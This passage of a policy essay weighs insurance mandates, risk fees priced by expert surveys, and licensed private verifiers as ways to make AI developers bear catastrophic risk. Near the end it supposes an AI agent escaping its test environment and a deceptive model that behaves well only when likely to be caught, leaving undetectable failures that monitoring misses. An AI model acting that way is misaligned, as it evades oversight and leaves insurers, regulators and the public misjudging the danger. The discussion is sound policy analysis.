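A government agency would estimate the damage from various disasters, and a regular survey of experts, including the developers' own, would estimate the probabilities. The survey would have to reward honesty, because nobody can wait for a catastrophe to see who was right. Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. Answers that turn out to be more common than the experts predicted earn a larger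 reward.

Suppose 100 experts say whether the yearly chance of a disaster is above 0.5%. On average they predict that 25 will say yes, but 40 do. Each "yes" scores ln(40/25), or 0.47, and each "no" scores ln(60/75), or −0.22. People tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who believes the risk is high will therefore expect others to underestimate how common that belief is, and will expect a better score for answering "yes" than for answering "no". This works only if most of the other experts answer honestly too.

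Developers would have a strong reason to lie, because a low estimate would reduce their fees. Trout proposes surveying mostly independent experts, fining collusion heavily and perhaps ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee. The deeper weakness is that the method rewards experts for reporting their beliefs honestly, and those beliefs can all contain the same mistake. A respondent who makes the same mistake as everyone else isn't penalized, whereas an insurer that misjudges a frequent risk eventually loses money.

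Still, the fee can reflect harm far beyond anyone's capital, as the same $1 trillion example shows.

| Who pays | Most they would pay | Average yearly cost at a 0.1% chance | Average yearly cost at a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| An insurer with Trout's $2 billion minimum | $2 billion | $2 million | $20 million |
| Private insurers and an industry pool as large as Price-Anderson's | $13.5 billion | $13.5 million | $135 million |
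| A program with the terrorism program's cap | $100 billion | $100 million | $1 billion |
| A developer charged the full expected harm in advance | No limit | $1 billion | $10 billion |

Only the advance fee rises by the full $9 billion when the chance goes from 0.1% to 1%. The fee restores the developer's incentive to reduce the risk, including the risk of extinction, but it doesn't give the government collecting it an incentive to estimate that risk accurately. Trout notes that governments are also judgment-proof against existential risks.

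He would spend the fees on safety research, adding more public money to projects that many developers support. Under the formula he recommends, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. Four developers giving $1 million each would produce $16 million, while one developer giving $4 million would produce only $4 million. The formula favors research that benefits the whole industry, but a company could exploit it by posing as several contributors, so the government would have to police fraud.

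### Licensed private verifiers

Legislators have shown more interest in licensing private verifiers than in requiring insurance. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill with sponsors from both parties, would make the largest developers hire a licensed verifier. Its predecessor, a June 2026 draft, called for audits twice a year, according to IAPP. In early September, LegiScan still listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. If Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

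States have tried different versions. California's SB 813 would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of a private organization accredited by the state's attorney general. Weil reports that the bill failed this session and expects similar ones to return. Connecticut enacted a multi-year pilot program in spring 2026. Its consumer-protection department may approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates will help a company defend itself in court but won't fully protect it. Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea.

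A verifier can lose no more than the value of its business. If its licence is worth $200 million in future profits, a 0.1% annual chance of losing it after a catastrophe is an expected loss of $200,000 a year, a tenth of the $2 billion insurer's. The verifier may also lose business by being strict, because the developer pays its fees. A legal shield like California's would reduce the developer's stake as well. Weil argues that a company with such protection will do whatever earns the certificate and have less reason to look for other ways to reduce the risk.

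Verifiers have one advantage over insurers. The House bill directs them to examine catastrophic risk, which an insurer with a small share of the loss might reasonably ignore. A regulator can also revoke a licence without waiting for a disaster. The two plans are compatible. Weil thinks Congress could add insurance to the House bill with an amendment, and CSIS wants licensed verifiers to supply the evidence that insurers lack.

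### Do precautions against small losses prevent large ones?

Weil's case for insurance doesn't depend on insurers being able to pay for catastrophes. He argues that the precautions that reduce ordinary claims, such as protecting models from theft, containing them during tests and monitoring what agents do, are largely the same ones that prevent disasters. His example is the July 2026 breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In his view, it involved the same weakened safeguards and failed containment that the worst scenarios would.

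The argument is convincing where a catastrophe would result from a chain of failures that also happen separately. In the study of reactor near misses from the 1970s, the events that could have led to core damage were often ordinary faults in equipment that would also have been involved in a severe accident. An AI agent that escapes its test environment may cause a $5 million claim on one occasion and something much worse on another. An insurer that insists on better containment to avoid the $5 million claims also reduces the risk of the worse outcome.

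Even then, an insurer will spend too little on safety. Suppose a basic monitoring system costs $10 million a year and prevents $15 million of insured losses. The insurer will want it, and the public gets extra protection for free. A better system costs another $50 million a year, prevents another $5 million of insured losses and lowers the annual chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. That reduction is worth $100 million a year to the public, but the insurer will turn the system down because it would save little more than $5 million of its own losses.

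Some dangers may produce no small claims. A model that could help someone start a pandemic might cause no insured loss until the first successful attack. Security against theft wouldn't stop an attacker who used the model through an ordinary account. The relevant precaution is a filter on biological questions, which loses the developer some legitimate customers and saves the insurer almost nothing in a normal year. Trout's narrow mandate would help, because the insurer would have to cover biological weapons by name and would lose $2 billion if the filter failed.

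Deception is a harder case because if a model learned to behave well whenever it was likely to get caught, monitoring would record fewer incidents and claims would fall. The insurer might then lower the premium while the most serious risk stayed the same or grew. A developer could unintentionally make the problem worse by training a model to avoid every failure its monitors detected, until the remaining failures were mostly ones they couldn't detect. Better methods for studying a model's internal workings might reveal the deception, but low claims would give an insurer little reason to pay for them.

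A precaution can also reduce small losses while making a shared failure larger. If insurers found that one model caused the fewest claims, they might offer discounts to businesses that used it. Ordinary errors would fall as more businesses switched to that model, but a hidden flaw in it would then affect far more of them at once.

Some catastrophes would involve no failure to control the AI. A government could use a secure, well-monitored and obedient system to seize power or fight a war. Better containment would not prevent this. The people harmed would be unlikely to win damages in court, so a liability insurer would have little to pay.
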